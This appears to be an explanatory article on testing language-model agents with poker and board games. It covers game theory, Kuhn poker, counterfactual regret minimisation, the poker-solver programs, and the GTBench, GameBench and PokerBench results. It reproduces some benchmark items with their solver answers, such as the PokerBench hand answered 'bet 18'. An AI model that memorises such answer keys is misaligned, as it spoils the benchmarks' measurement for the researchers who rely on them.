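# Poker and board games as tests of strategic behaviour in language-model agents

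## Poker, equilibrium and solvers: the background

Researches use poker and board games to test how large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act against an opponent. A program describes the position to the model in text, the model replies with a move, and the program plays it. The software and prompts that connect the model to the game are called the harness. Some tests compare the model's play with that of a solver, a program that computes a strategy against which even a perfect opponent gains almost nothing. In others, models play each other or weak opponents whose mistakes a good player should exploit. The tests concern four abilities: bluffing, reading an opponent, exploiting weak play, and staying close to the play that game theory prescribes. The results are hard to interpret largely because scores combine these abilities, and a player can have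 some without the others.

Researchers used poker to study strategic behaviour long before language models existed. Poker is a game of imperfect information, in which a player cannot see everything that matters, such as the opponent's cards, unlike chess, a game of perfect information in which both players see the whole position. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues recall that Émile Borel and John von Neumann, two founders of game theory, wanted a mathematical account of bluffing. Von Neumann thought chess a poor model of human affairs because "real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics of deception."

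### The game and its units

The standard research game is heads-up no-limit hold'em, a two-player form of Texas Hold'em in which a player may bet any amount up to all their chips. Each hand begins with two forced bets. The dealer posts the small blind, and the opponent posts the big blind, which is twice as large. Each player receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. Three public cards (the flop) are then dealt face up, followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each deal.

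A player who faces a bet may fold, which gives up the pot, call, which matches the bet, or raise, which matches it and adds more. A player who faces no bet may check, which stakes nothing, or bet. If neither player has folded by the end of the last betting round, both show their cards, and the player with the better five-card hand from their seven available cards wins the pot. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a format in which each player starts every hand with 200 big blinds, regardless of the previous hand's result, so that each hand is an independent sample of the same game.

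Because private cards are hidden, a good player thinks about the opponent's range, which is the set of hands the opponent could hold at that point and the probability of each. Each bet or check changes the range in a way that depends on what the opponent believes about the player's own cards, and this circularity makes poker hard to compute. The game is also very large, with more than 10^160 decision points, compared with roughly 10^170 for go.

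Poker players measure results in big blinds won per 100 hands, written bb/100. Researchers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand, written mbb/hand (or mbb/g, for "game"), and 10 mbb/hand equals 1 bb/100. A player who folds every hand loses one big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the others, an average loss of 75 bb/100. Strong professionals win about 5 bb/100, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), and Moravčík and colleagues give the same figure as a rule of thumb.

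Luck can easily hide a margin of that size. In the DeepStack match, described below, the raw result over 44,852 hands had a 95% margin of error of 22 bb/100, more than four times a professional's usual edge. Later tests therefore use statistical methods that remove part of the luck.

### Strategies and equilibrium

Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. This would not hold if a casino took a fee, so the research games leave the fee out. A strategy is a complete plan that gives a probability for each legal action in every situation a player can tell apart. Game theorists call such a situation an information set. It contains all the states of the game that look the same to the player who must act. For example, if player two holds a queen and sees a bet, the states for each hand player one might hold belong to the same information set,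 and player two must use the same probabilities in all of them.

A pure strategy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a mixed strategy chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. Rock-paper-scissors shows why randomising helps. An opponent who spots a pattern in a player's choices can beat it, but a player who picks each gesture at random with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent.

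That even mix is one half of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's average result is the same in every equilibrium and is called the value of the game. A player who adopts an equilibrium strategy gets at least that value on average against any opponent. This is because the opponent's equilibrium strategy is already a best response, so any other strategy earns them the same or less, and whatever they lose goes to the equilibrium player. Poker players call equilibrium play GTO, for "game-theory optimal". The name is slightly misleading, because an equilibrium strategy is the best protection against an unknown opponent but often well short of the best way to beat a weak one.

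### Kuhn poker and the arithmetic of bluffing

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough to solve by hand. The deck has three cards, here a king, a queen and a jack. Each player antes 1 chip and receives one card, and the only bet allowed is 1 chip. The betting can go five ways.

| Betting | Result for player one |
|---|---|
| Check, check | Higher card wins 1 |
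| Check, bet, fold | Loses 1 |
| Check, bet, call | Higher card wins 2 |
| Bet, fold | Wins 1 |
| Bet, call | Higher card wins 2 |

A player should never call a bet with the jack, which cannot win, or fold the king, which cannot lose. Betting first with the queen doesn't help either, because an opponent with the jack will fold and one with the king will call. The equilibrium probabilities for the remaining five choices are given below, where *a* is any number from 0 to 1/3.

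| Choice | Probability in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Player one bets first with the king | 3*a* |
| Player one bets first with the jack | *a* |
| Player one checks the queen, then calls a bet | *a* + 1/3 |
| Player two calls a bet with the queen | 1/3 |
| Player two bets with the jack after a check | 1/3 |

When player two holds the queen and faces a bet, player one is equally likely to have been dealt the king or the jack. Player one bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, so a quarter of the bets are bluffs. If player two folds, they lose their 1-chip ante. If they call, they win 2 chips a quarter of the time and lose 2 chips otherwise, for an average loss of 1 chip (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 2 = −1), the same as folding. At any other betting ratio, player two could gain by always calling with the queen (if player one bluffed more) or always folding it (if player one bluffed less).

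A similar calculation gives player two's calling rate with the queen. With the jack, player one loses 1 chip by checking, whichever card player two holds. Betting loses 2 chips against the king. Against the queen, if player two calls with probability *c*, betting earns an average of (1 − *c*) × 1 − *c* × 2, or 1 − 3*c*. The average over the two cases is (−2 + 1 − 3*c*)/2, which equals −1, the same as checking, when *c* is 1/3. If player two calls less often than that, player one has a reason to bluff with every jack.

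The value of the game takes a few more lines:

- With the jack, player one averages −1, as just shown.
- With the king, a bet wins 1 against the jack and, because player two calls a third of the time with the queen, 4/3 against the queen. The average is 7/6.
- With the queen, player one checks. Calling and folding to a bet again come out level, so it is simplest to count every bet as a fold. Player one then loses 1 against the king, and against the jack wins 1 two times in three and loses 1 the third time, which is +1/3. The average is −1/3.

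Player one gets each card a third of the time, so they average (−1 + 7/6 − 1/3)/3 = −1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this disadvantage to having to act first.

The calculation uses only the ante, the bet and the deal, with no term for nerve or for reading an opponent's face, yet its solution still includes bluffing. Player one can avoid bluffing by setting *a* to zero, which means never betting first, but player two's equilibrium strategy is unique and includes betting a jack one time in three after a check. Bluffing makes the opponent call more often, so strong hands win more.

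The right amount of bluffing depends on the size of the bet relative to the ante, so a count of bluffs means little without the bet sizes. When Kuhn let the ante and the bet vary, he found that for bets smaller than the ante, player one should always bet the king and should bluff with the jack with probability equal to the bet divided by the bet plus two antes. If the bet is half the ante, player one should bluff with the jack one time in five. Once the bet is twice the ante, there is an equilibrium in which neither player bluffs, and the game is worth zero.

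A similar rule covers the more general case where one player appears to be ahead and the other has an apparent probability *P* of holding the better hand. For a pot *K* times the size of the bet, *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the bluffing probability as (1/(1 + *K*)) × (*P*/(1 − *P*)) and the calling probability as *K*/(1 + *K*). If the bet is the size of the pot and *P* is a quarter, the player who appears to be behind should bluff one time in six, and the opponent should call half the time. Kuhn's game fits this rule. The two antes make *K* equal to 2, and the king and the jack are equally likely, so the formula gives one bluff for every three bets with the king. The calling probability is two thirds, which player two reaches against a bluff by always calling with the king and calling one time in three with the queen.

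### Best response and exploitability

An equilibrium strategy is designed for the worst-case opponent. When the opponent's strategy is known, the best response is the strategy that earns the most against it. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses to its best response, compared with equilibrium play. An exact equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

As a small example from Kuhn poker, suppose player two follows the equilibrium strategy except that they never call with the queen. They lose nothing by this against an equilibrium player one, because calling and folding with the queen have the same expected value. But a player one who knows about the habit will bet every jack, and will check every king to give player two's jack the chance to bluff. Betting the jack now wins 1 chip against the queen and loses 2 against the king, an average of −1/2, compared with −1 for the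 jack at equilibrium. Player one is dealt the jack in a third of hands, so their average rises by 1/6 of a chip per hand, from −1/18 to +1/9. Player two's strategy therefore has an exploitability of 1/6, although no match against an equilibrium opponent would reveal it.

Provost and colleagues distinguish expected value (EV) mistakes from frequency mistakes. An EV mistake is an action that loses value against equilibrium play, such as calling a bet with the jack in Kuhn poker, which loses 2 chips when folding would lose 1. A player makes a frequency mistake by choosing sound actions in the wrong proportions, such as never calling with the queen. In rock-paper-scissors, every gesture earns zero on average against an even mix of the three, so all errors are frequency mistakes. A player who always throws rock therefore breaks even on average against a perfect player.

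The same gap between results and exploitability appears in full-sized poker. Act1 and Slumbot, two programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, finished within 2 bb/100 of each other in head-to-head play, but Moravčík and colleagues found Act1 less exploitable by about 130 bb/100. Slumbot later became a public practice opponent for other programs.

Nobody can compute the exact exploitability of a no-limit strategy, because the best response would have to cover the whole game. The DeepStack team used a shortcut called local best response. It uses the opponent's true action probabilities to work out their range at each point, then picks the reply that looks best assuming no more betting will follow. Its winnings are a lower bound on the opponent's exploitability. Against three leading competition programs it won over 300 bb/100, four times what a player loses by folding every hand.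 A poker program can output all the probabilities this method needs, but a language model that returns one move at a time does not, so a tester would have to estimate them by asking the same question many times.

### The price of exploitation

A player exploits an opponent by deviating from equilibrium play to win more from the opponent's mistakes. This requires opponent modelling, which means inferring how the opponent plays and choosing actions accordingly. It also leaves the player open to exploitation.

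Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round on average. The even mix of all three moves averages zero against this opponent. But always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round.

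A more cautious player might deliberately throw paper in one round out of five and use the even mix in the others. This reduces the gain to 0.05 a round and the greatest possible loss to 0.2. Mixing paper with equilibrium play scales both figures in proportion, so their ratio stays the same. At any mixture, the player comes out ahead if the opponent remains exploitable in more than four rounds for each round in which they counter with scissors. The player has to judge whether the opponent will behave that way, because game theory cannot determine it.

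An opponent's habits are harder to judge in poker because a hand that ends in a fold usually shows no cards. A player who suspects a bluff and folds never learns whether it was one, and the evidence comes mostly from hands that reached a showdown. Several algorithms limit a player's risk of being exploited while trying to exploit an opponent, but only by giving up most of the more aggressive ways to profit. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who designed the poker program Libratus, judged the risk not worth taking. Libratus did almost no exploiting and used its opponents' bets only to find which parts of its own strategy needed more work.

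When a language model plays a near-equilibrium opponent, there is little to exploit, so a model that adapts well will look no better than one that cannot adapt. Against a weak opponent, a strict equilibrium player wins less than it could, and a reckless one may come out ahead. Neither kind of match therefore measures both how soundly a model plays and how well it adapts.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

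Kuhn could find his equilibrium with pencil and paper. For larger games, the usual method is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR starts with a strategy that has no merit and improves it by playing the game against itself millions or billions of times.

The basic operation is regret matching. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with a round of rock-paper-scissors in which a player throws rock, the opponent throws paper, and the player loses 1. Paper would have tied, which is 1 better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 better, so the regrets for rock, paper and scissors are 0, 1 and 2. The player next chooses each gesture in proportion to its regret, with probabilities 0, 1/3 and 2/3. If the player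 then throws scissors and the opponent throws rock, the regrets for that round are 1, 2 and 0. The total regrets are now 1, 3 and 2, and the new probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

CFR carries this out separately at every information set of a game with many moves:

1. Give both players a strategy that picks every legal action with equal probability.
2. Go through the game with the current strategies. At each information set, work out the average result of each action and the average result of the current mix of actions.
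3. Subtract the second from the first. The difference is the regret for not having taken that action every time.
4. Multiply the regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to this point, assuming the player had done everything to get there. This "what if" assumption is the counterfactual part.
5. Add the result to a running total for that action.
6. Set the new strategy in proportion to the positive totals, or back to equal probabilities if there are none.
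7. Repeat from step 2, and at the end return the average of all the strategies used along the way.

Two passes through Kuhn poker show the process at work. At the start, player one with the jack bets half the time. Player two calls half of all bets whatever they hold, so a bluff averages −0.5, while checking (and then sometimes calling with the jack, which is a bad idea) averages −1.25. The current half-and-half mix gives −0.875. The regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for checking, and on the second pass player one bets every jack. (Step 4 multiplies both numbers by the same factor here, so it can stay out of the sum.)

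Player two has been learning too, and now calls every bet with the queen or the king. A bluff therefore loses 2 chips, while checking and folding would lose 1. This difference adds 1 to the total for checking and leaves the total for betting unchanged. The totals are now 0.625 for checking and 0.375 for betting, so on the third pass player one bluffs with probability 0.375.

The strategies keep swinging like this, with each player overcorrecting for what the other did last. Their average converges, but the last strategy may be a poor one. Neller and Lanctot call this the most commonly misunderstood thing about CFR.

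The average approaches an equilibrium because a player with low total regret could not have done much better with any single fixed strategy against everything the opponent did. If that holds for both players, each one's average strategy is close to a best response to the other's, and an equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that if both players' average regret is below some number ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy. They also showed that keeping regret low at each information set keeps the total low, so the computer can treat each decision separately. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of passes, so halving it takes four times as many passes.

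Memory and time are the main obstacles. Early programs dealt with them by abstraction, solving a smaller game that resembles the real one. They treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, so a program might treat an opponent's $101 bet as $100. The local best response results showed that a strategy could be almost perfect in the smaller game and still have large weaknesses in the real one.

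CFR is still the usual source of the reference strategy. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) uses a faster variant, CFR+, to judge language models' play in Kuhn poker and four other small games.

### The solver record, 2015 to 2019

Cepheus, a program from the University of Alberta, came first. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that Cepheus had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, the variant with fixed bet sizes. That game has about 3 × 10^14 decision points, few enough to solve it without abstraction. The team ran CFR+ for 68.5 days on 200 computers (900 core-years), and the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/hand, or about 0.1 bb/100.

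"Essentially" here means that a lifetime of play would not be enough to show with 95% confidence that Cepheus's strategy falls short of perfect. This holds even for someone who plays the best response to Cepheus without error, 200 hands an hour and 12 hours a day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The solution also answered some old questions among players. Being the dealer is worth between 8.77 and 8.97 bb/100, and the dealer should almost never open by just calling, which Cepheus does 0.06% of the time.

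No-limit hold'em is far too big for that approach. DeepStack, also from Alberta, solved the part of the game just ahead at each decision instead of storing a complete strategy. It used a neural network to estimate what each possible hand would be worth beyond that point, much as a chess program looks a few moves ahead and then evaluates the position. Moravčík and colleagues trained the main network on ten million random poker situations that they had solved beforehand. In late 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played the program, and it won by 49.2 bb/100. Local best response, which had beaten the older programs heavily, lost to DeepStack by at least 35 bb/100 in every setting its makers tried. That is good evidence of a sound strategy, but local best response gives only a lower bound on how much a strategy can be exploited, so it cannot rule out weaknesses.

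Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opponents. Over 20 days in January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four heads-up specialists and won by 14.7 bb/100, about three times a strong professional's usual margin. It used a precomputed strategy for the early betting and calculated its strategy for the later rounds during play. Overnight, it worked out replies to the bet sizes its opponents had been using to probe it. Brown and Sandholm point out that the professionals who faced DeepStack did not specialise in heads-up play, so DeepStack's larger winning margin does not show that it was the stronger program. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus used more than 15 million core-hours of computation.

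Pluribus, a 2019 program by the two researchers behind Libratus, also beat professionals, this time at six-player poker. Its method had less theoretical support than Libratus's.

### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, anything that hurts one player helps the other, so the worst an opponent can do is play well, and an equilibrium strategy already allows for that. This no longer holds with three players, because two opponents can, by accident or by agreement, play in a way that makes the third lose money even though one of the two also loses by it. Brown and Sandholm prefer the heads-up (two-player) game for research partly because it rules out collusion and prevents a bad player's errors from making a mediocre player look good.

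In one family of equilibria for three-player Kuhn poker, which uses a four-card deck, the second player can move chips between the first and third players by changing a single probability in their own strategy. All three remain in equilibrium, and the second player's own result stays at −1/48 of a chip per hand. The first and third players can therefore earn more or less without making any mistake themselves.

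Players can also do badly by following different equilibria. Neller and Lanctot describe a couple choosing between a film and a football match, who would each rather go together than alone. Going to the film together is an equilibrium, and so is going to the match together. If one goes to the film and the other to the match, neither gets anything, although each has played their part of an equilibrium. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. Adding a third player who loses whatever the couple gains makes the game zero-sum but does not remove the problem.

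A solver can still produce strong strategies for six-player poker, as Pluribus did, but the evidence for their strength comes from matches against particular opponents. The same is true of language models at a full table, because their winnings depend on the other players and the game has no fixed value to compare those winnings with.

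## GTBench: ten games against a search program

Each of the poker programs described so far was built for one kind of game. A language model can attempt any game explained to it in text, so early tests covered many games at once. *GTBench* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on ten games, played against conventional programs and against each other. The games ran on *OpenSpiel* (2019), an open-source library from DeepMind and its collaborators that contains many games and algorithms for playing them.

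| Game | What the players do | Hidden information | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Try to mark three squares in a row | No | No |
| Connect Four | Drop discs into columns to line up four | No | No |
| Breakthrough | Race a piece to the far side of a 3 × 8 board | No | No |
| Nim | Take matches from piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7; whoever takes the last one loses | No | No |
| Iterated prisoner's dilemma | Repeatedly choose to stay silent or testify | No | No |
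| Pig | Roll a die for points, and stop before a 1 wipes out the turn | No | Yes |
| Kuhn poker | Bet on one card from a deck of three | Yes | Yes |
| Liar's dice | Bid on two dice, seeing only one, or call the other player a liar | Yes | Yes |
| Blind auction | Submit a sealed bid; the highest bidder pays their own bid | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiation | Divide goods that each player values differently | Yes | Yes |

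### Monte Carlo tree search

In nine of the games the main opponent was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which picks a move by playing out many imaginary games from the current position:

1. Follow the moves examined so far, favouring those that have done well but sometimes trying neglected ones.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree.
3. Finish the game from there with random moves.
4. Credit the result to every position along the path.
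5. Repeat, then play the move with the best record.

Duan and colleagues allowed 1,000 of these simulations per move. The method needs to know only a game's rules, so one program could play almost all the games. But basic MCTS suits games in which both players see everything. When cards are hidden, it is not guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, because the value of a bet depends on what the opponent believes.

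For the prisoner's dilemma, GTBench used tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A program that moved at random served as a minimum standard.

### The relative-advantage score

The score for each pairing is the normalised relative advantage (NRA):

NRA = (model's total − opponent's total) / (model's total + opponent's total)

In a zero-sum game, a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In the other games, each player's total is the sum of the rewards it earned. A model that wins 10 matches out of 50, draws 10 and loses 30 has a total of 15 against the opponent's 35, so its NRA is (15 − 35)/50, or −0.4. The scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even result. Two flawless tic-tac-toe players both score 0, because every game between them is a draw.

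### The 2024 results

The models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and several open models, such as Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and CodeLlama. Each pairing played 50 valid matches, and each side moved first in half of them.

In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough and Nim, the models beat random play comfortably but scored −1 against MCTS, losing almost every game. The results in liar's dice were similar. In the other games, their scores against the conventional opponents were close to zero, and GPT-4 outscored MCTS in Kuhn poker. Duan and colleagues concluded that language models fail at deterministic games with complete information but are competitive when chance is involved.

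The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is much weaker than for the first. Chance makes results more even, whatever the players' skill. A match of Kuhn poker is a single hand, and over 50 hands between equal players the NRA has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.28. When the models played each other, GPT-4 had the highest average rating across five games but came fourth out of six in Kuhn poker, behind Mistral-7B, a small open model.

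Duan and colleagues read 157 of GPT-4's turns to find its errors. The most common, at 45%, was a move that did not fit the model's own reasonable plan. In another third, GPT-4 overlooked an immediate win or loss. In one Nim example, a model used the right method but got the sum wrong. A player wins at Nim by leaving piles whose sizes, written in binary and added without carrying, total zero (the rule changes slightly near the end). Facing piles of 3, 5 and 7, the model calculated the total as 4 and took four matches from the pile of 5. The total is actually 1, and taking one match from any pile would have won.

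Duan and colleagues also reported that training on code "greatly benefits strategic reasoning." Their best evidence is CodeLlama, which averaged −0.01 against GPT-3.5, while the larger Llama-2-70b chat model averaged −0.20. The other comparison is less convincing because a small DeepSeek coding model only slightly outscored a chat model ten times its size (−0.03 versus −0.05) and did clearly worse at the deterministic games (−0.14 versus 0.10).

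Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to think step by step before moving, made little difference to the stronger models. GPT-4's average score against GPT-3.5 was 0.13 with or without it, while CodeLlama's fell from −0.01 to −0.09. GPT-3.5 did worse with each of five other wordings of the instruction than with a plain request for a move.

### GameBench and its human player

A few months later, *GameBench* (Costarelli, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on nine less familiar games, such as *Hive*, *Santorini* and *Sea Battle*, for which its designers knew of no published strategy guides or dedicated strategy forums. In games widely discussed online, such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, a model might remember good moves instead of working them out. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played each other, a random player and a human.

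The ratings come from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a number β and sets the probability that player *i* beats player *j* at e^β*i* / (e^β*i* + e^β*j*). The human was rated 1.76, and the best model, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, was rated 0.16. With that gap of 1.60, the human would be expected to beat GPT-4 about 83% of the time. Random play was rated −0.50, and GPT-4 without chain-of-thought prompting came last at −0.89. The prompting made a large difference to GPT-4 here, although it had made none in GTBench.

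The human comparison is limited because it relies on one of the benchmark's creators, joined by a friend for *Codenames*, who played as many matches as they had time for. They were told to skip two social deduction games, yet the results table lists a human rating for both. The overall ratings are also sensitive to a single game. Costarelli and colleagues attribute GPT-4's last place mostly to *Sea Battle* and acknowledge that leaving it out changes the results significantly.

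### Recording the reasoning

Neither benchmark's main score shows why a model chose its moves. *Game Reasoning Arena* (Cipolina-Kun, Nezhurina and Jitsev, 2025) presents a framework, built on OpenSpiel, that collects the model's reasoning with each move. The prompt describes the position and lists the legal actions, and the model must write out its reasoning before it names an action, so that it cannot simply justify a choice it has already made. In Kuhn poker, the prompt also gives the player's card, the betting so far and the size of the pot. The correct bluffing rate depends on the ante and the bet size, which GTBench's prompt left out.

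The software then sorts the explanations into seven types by key words. An explanation containing "block" or "prevent" counts as blocking, one containing "center column" as positional reasoning, and one containing "opponent" or "their move" as opponent modelling. By this measure, the open model Kimi K2 relied almost entirely on opponent modelling in Kuhn poker and used a wider mix of types in Connect Four. Cipolina-Kun and colleagues take such differences as a sign that stronger models adapt their reasoning to the game.

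The labels can't support much of that. It is hard to explain any decision in Kuhn poker without the word "opponent", and a model that writes "my opponent bet, so I fold" gets the same label as one that correctly works out how often the opponent bluffs. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examines reasoning more closely, using GPT-5 to go through other models' reasoning in a four-in-a-row game and reconstruct the tree of moves and replies that each one considered. That required complete reasoning records, which were available for only 14 of the 27 models.

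### What a win rate against a fixed program measures

A model's win rate depends on how strong its opponent is, and testers can change the strength of MCTS by changing the number of simulations it runs. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains language models through self-play, reports that one model's average tic-tac-toe result in one of the two seats was 0.51 against MCTS with 100 simulations and −0.28 against MCTS with 1,000.

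The same number of simulations also makes MCTS stronger in some games than in others. Duan and colleagues described their MCTS opponent as near-optimal in all four deterministic games. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested newer models at Nim against MCTS with the same 1,000 simulations and the same starting piles, from which the second player can always win. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won all 100 games, including the 50 in which MCTS moved second. MCTS therefore often makes mistakes at Nim, even though the models of 2024 were losing to it.

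Nim also distinguishes playing soundly from exploiting an opponent's mistakes. Against a perfect opponent, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each won 50 games out of 100, the most any player can win when the players take turns going first. Against MCTS, Gemini won 100 games and GPT-5.4 won 86, so GPT-5.4 took less advantage of the opponent's errors.

Distance from equilibrium is another matter, and here GTBench's scoring is actively misleading for poker. It counts hands won and ignores chips, so calling a bet and losing costs no more than folding. Suppose a player bets or calls at every turn in Kuhn poker and never folds, and the opponent plays the equilibrium strategy (with *a* set to zero when acting first):

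- If the opponent has the jack, they fold, and the player wins 1 chip.
- If the opponent has the queen, they fold two times in three. When they call, the player is equally likely to win or lose 2 chips. The player wins 5/6 of these hands and averages 2/3 of a chip.
- If the opponent has the king, they call, and the player loses 2 chips.

In either seat, the player wins 11 hands out of 18, for an expected NRA of 0.22, but loses an average of 1/9 of a chip per hand. GPT-4's lead over MCTS in Kuhn poker could therefore reflect a reluctance to fold as easily as good judgement.

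Duan and colleagues used regret to estimate closeness to equilibrium in two other games. In the prisoner's dilemma, their formula assigns a player the most regret when both players stay silent. GPT-4 stayed silent more often than CodeLlama and so appeared further from equilibrium. Later poker studies compare models with solvers instead. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), for example, uses a solver based on counterfactual regret minimisation.

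Illegal moves complicate the score further. Duan and colleagues replaced any match that contained one with a new match. CodeLlama with chain-of-thought prompting completed only 58% of its Breakthrough matches, so it needed about 86 attempts to produce 50 valid results. Its score covers only the matches in which it followed the rules. Game Reasoning Arena has the opposite problem of combining illegal moves and poor ones in a single error rate.

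The choice can reverse a finding. In Rada and Lisý's tic-tac-toe games, the open model GPT-OSS 120B had these results:

| Opponent | Draws | Losses | Illegal or unreadable moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 68 | 9 | 23 |
| Perfect play | 80 | 12 | 8 |

The model lost 32 games to the weaker opponent and 20 to MCTS if a failed move counts as a loss. When games with failed moves are left out, it lost 13% of the rest to the weaker opponent and 12% to MCTS. Counting forfeits separately avoids this problem. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro lost all 200 of its games to a search-based program in both backgammon and Connect Four, and that every backgammon loss was a forfeit but only three of the Connect Four losses were.

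### The 2024 conclusions since then

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still repeats GTBench's finding that language models fail at deterministic games with complete information. For two of the four games this is out of date. Against MCTS with 1,000 simulations, the three strongest models that Rada and Lisý tested drew between 96 and 100 of their 100 tic-tac-toe games and won between 86 and 100 at Nim. One of the three, GLM-5.2, is an open model, so the gap between open and commercial models that GTBench reported has largely closed in these games too. (Duan and colleagues had already seen Llama 3 catch up.)

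Each of the three models still lost all ten of its Connect Four games, after about ten of its own moves on average. They lost even though each went first in half of its games and the first player can force a win. MCTS was allowed 5,000 simulations per move here, five times as many as in GTBench, and ten games is a small sample. The result may also not hold for newer models.

Step-by-step reasoning looks far more useful than it did in 2024. Models now learn to reason at length during training, and users can often set how much they reason. When Rada and Lisý raised this setting from low to high, the share of sound tic-tac-toe moves rose from 73% to 88% for GPT-5 nano and from 76% to 92% for GPT-5 mini. At the high setting, GPT-5 nano averaged 7,248 tokens (word fragments) per move, whereas GTBench had capped each reply at 1,024.

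Rada and Lisý also tested whether models rely on memorised games, the concern that motivated GameBench. They disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning sets are exactly the rows, columns and diagonals of the usual board. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS played noticeably worse in a harder version with 5 added to every number, but most of the other models did not. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its recorded reasoning but still chose a sound move 99% of the time, which is hard to explain by memory of the original game alone.

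The 2024 tests established little about games of chance and hidden information, because near-even results over 50 matches could have many explanations. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) provided better evidence by using 27 betting games with known solutions. It found that leading models match the equilibrium value in these games, while weaker models fall short of it. Other tests no longer use a fixed program as the opponent. In the chess part of *Game Arena* (2026), for example, models are rated by playing each other.

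## PokerBench: single decisions marked against a solver

Full matches are a slow way to measure poker skill, because it takes thousands of hands for luck to average out. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests single decisions without playing the model against an opponent. Each item describes a situation partway through a hand, and the model's chosen action is compared with a solver's answer. The benchmark is meant to give developers a quick check during training, so that they don't need to have a model play tens of thousands of hands after every change.

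The test has 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit hold'em, in which everyone starts with 100 big blinds. The decision comes before the flop in 1,000 and after it in 10,000. The pre-flop answers come from the poker-training service GTO Wizard's strategies, and the rest come from a solver called WASM-Postflop. Because players treat similar flops in similar ways, Zhuang and colleagues sorted the flops into 11 types and drew equally from each.

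Zhuang and colleagues also balanced the correct answers. Folding is so often correct in poker that a model that always folded would score close to 90% on an unbalanced sample. They report that folding, calling and checking are each correct in a quarter of the benchmark's decisions, and betting or raising in the remaining quarter. A model that always folds or always calls therefore scores 25%.

### One item and its marks

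In one item, the player holds K♦ J♠. They raised to 2 big blinds before the flop, and the big blind called. The flop was K♠ 7♥ 2♦, and both players checked. The turn was J♣. The player bet 3, the big blind raised to 10, and the player called. The river is 7♣, the big blind checks, and the pot is 24. The prompt describes all this in plain English and includes an instruction not to explain the answer. The solver's answer is "bet 18".

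Each reply gets two marks. Action accuracy covers only the type of action, while exact match also requires the right amount.

| Reply | Action accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 18 | Right | Right |
| Bet 12 | Right | Wrong |
| Check | Wrong | Wrong |

Exact-match scoring is strict about bet sizes because the prompt doesn't list the sizes the solver allowed. In a similar item on the same board, the player holds two eights and the correct answer is to check. The *PokerBench* data file lists only two available moves, "Check" and "Bet 24", so the solver considered a single bet size, and a model that bets has to guess it. *SpinGPT* (2025), which tests a poker-playing language model in a similar way, also reports a more tolerant score that accepts any amount within half a big blind of the correct one.

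### Scores in 2024

Zhuang and colleagues tested five general-purpose models after showing each one a solved example of every type of action. They then fine-tuned three small models, training them further on 110,000 solved situations from a separate training set.

| Model | Action accuracy | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.8% | 39.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 48.3% | 36.5% |
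| Llama 3 8B | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 79.9% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 2B, fine-tuned | 62.7% | 51.8% |

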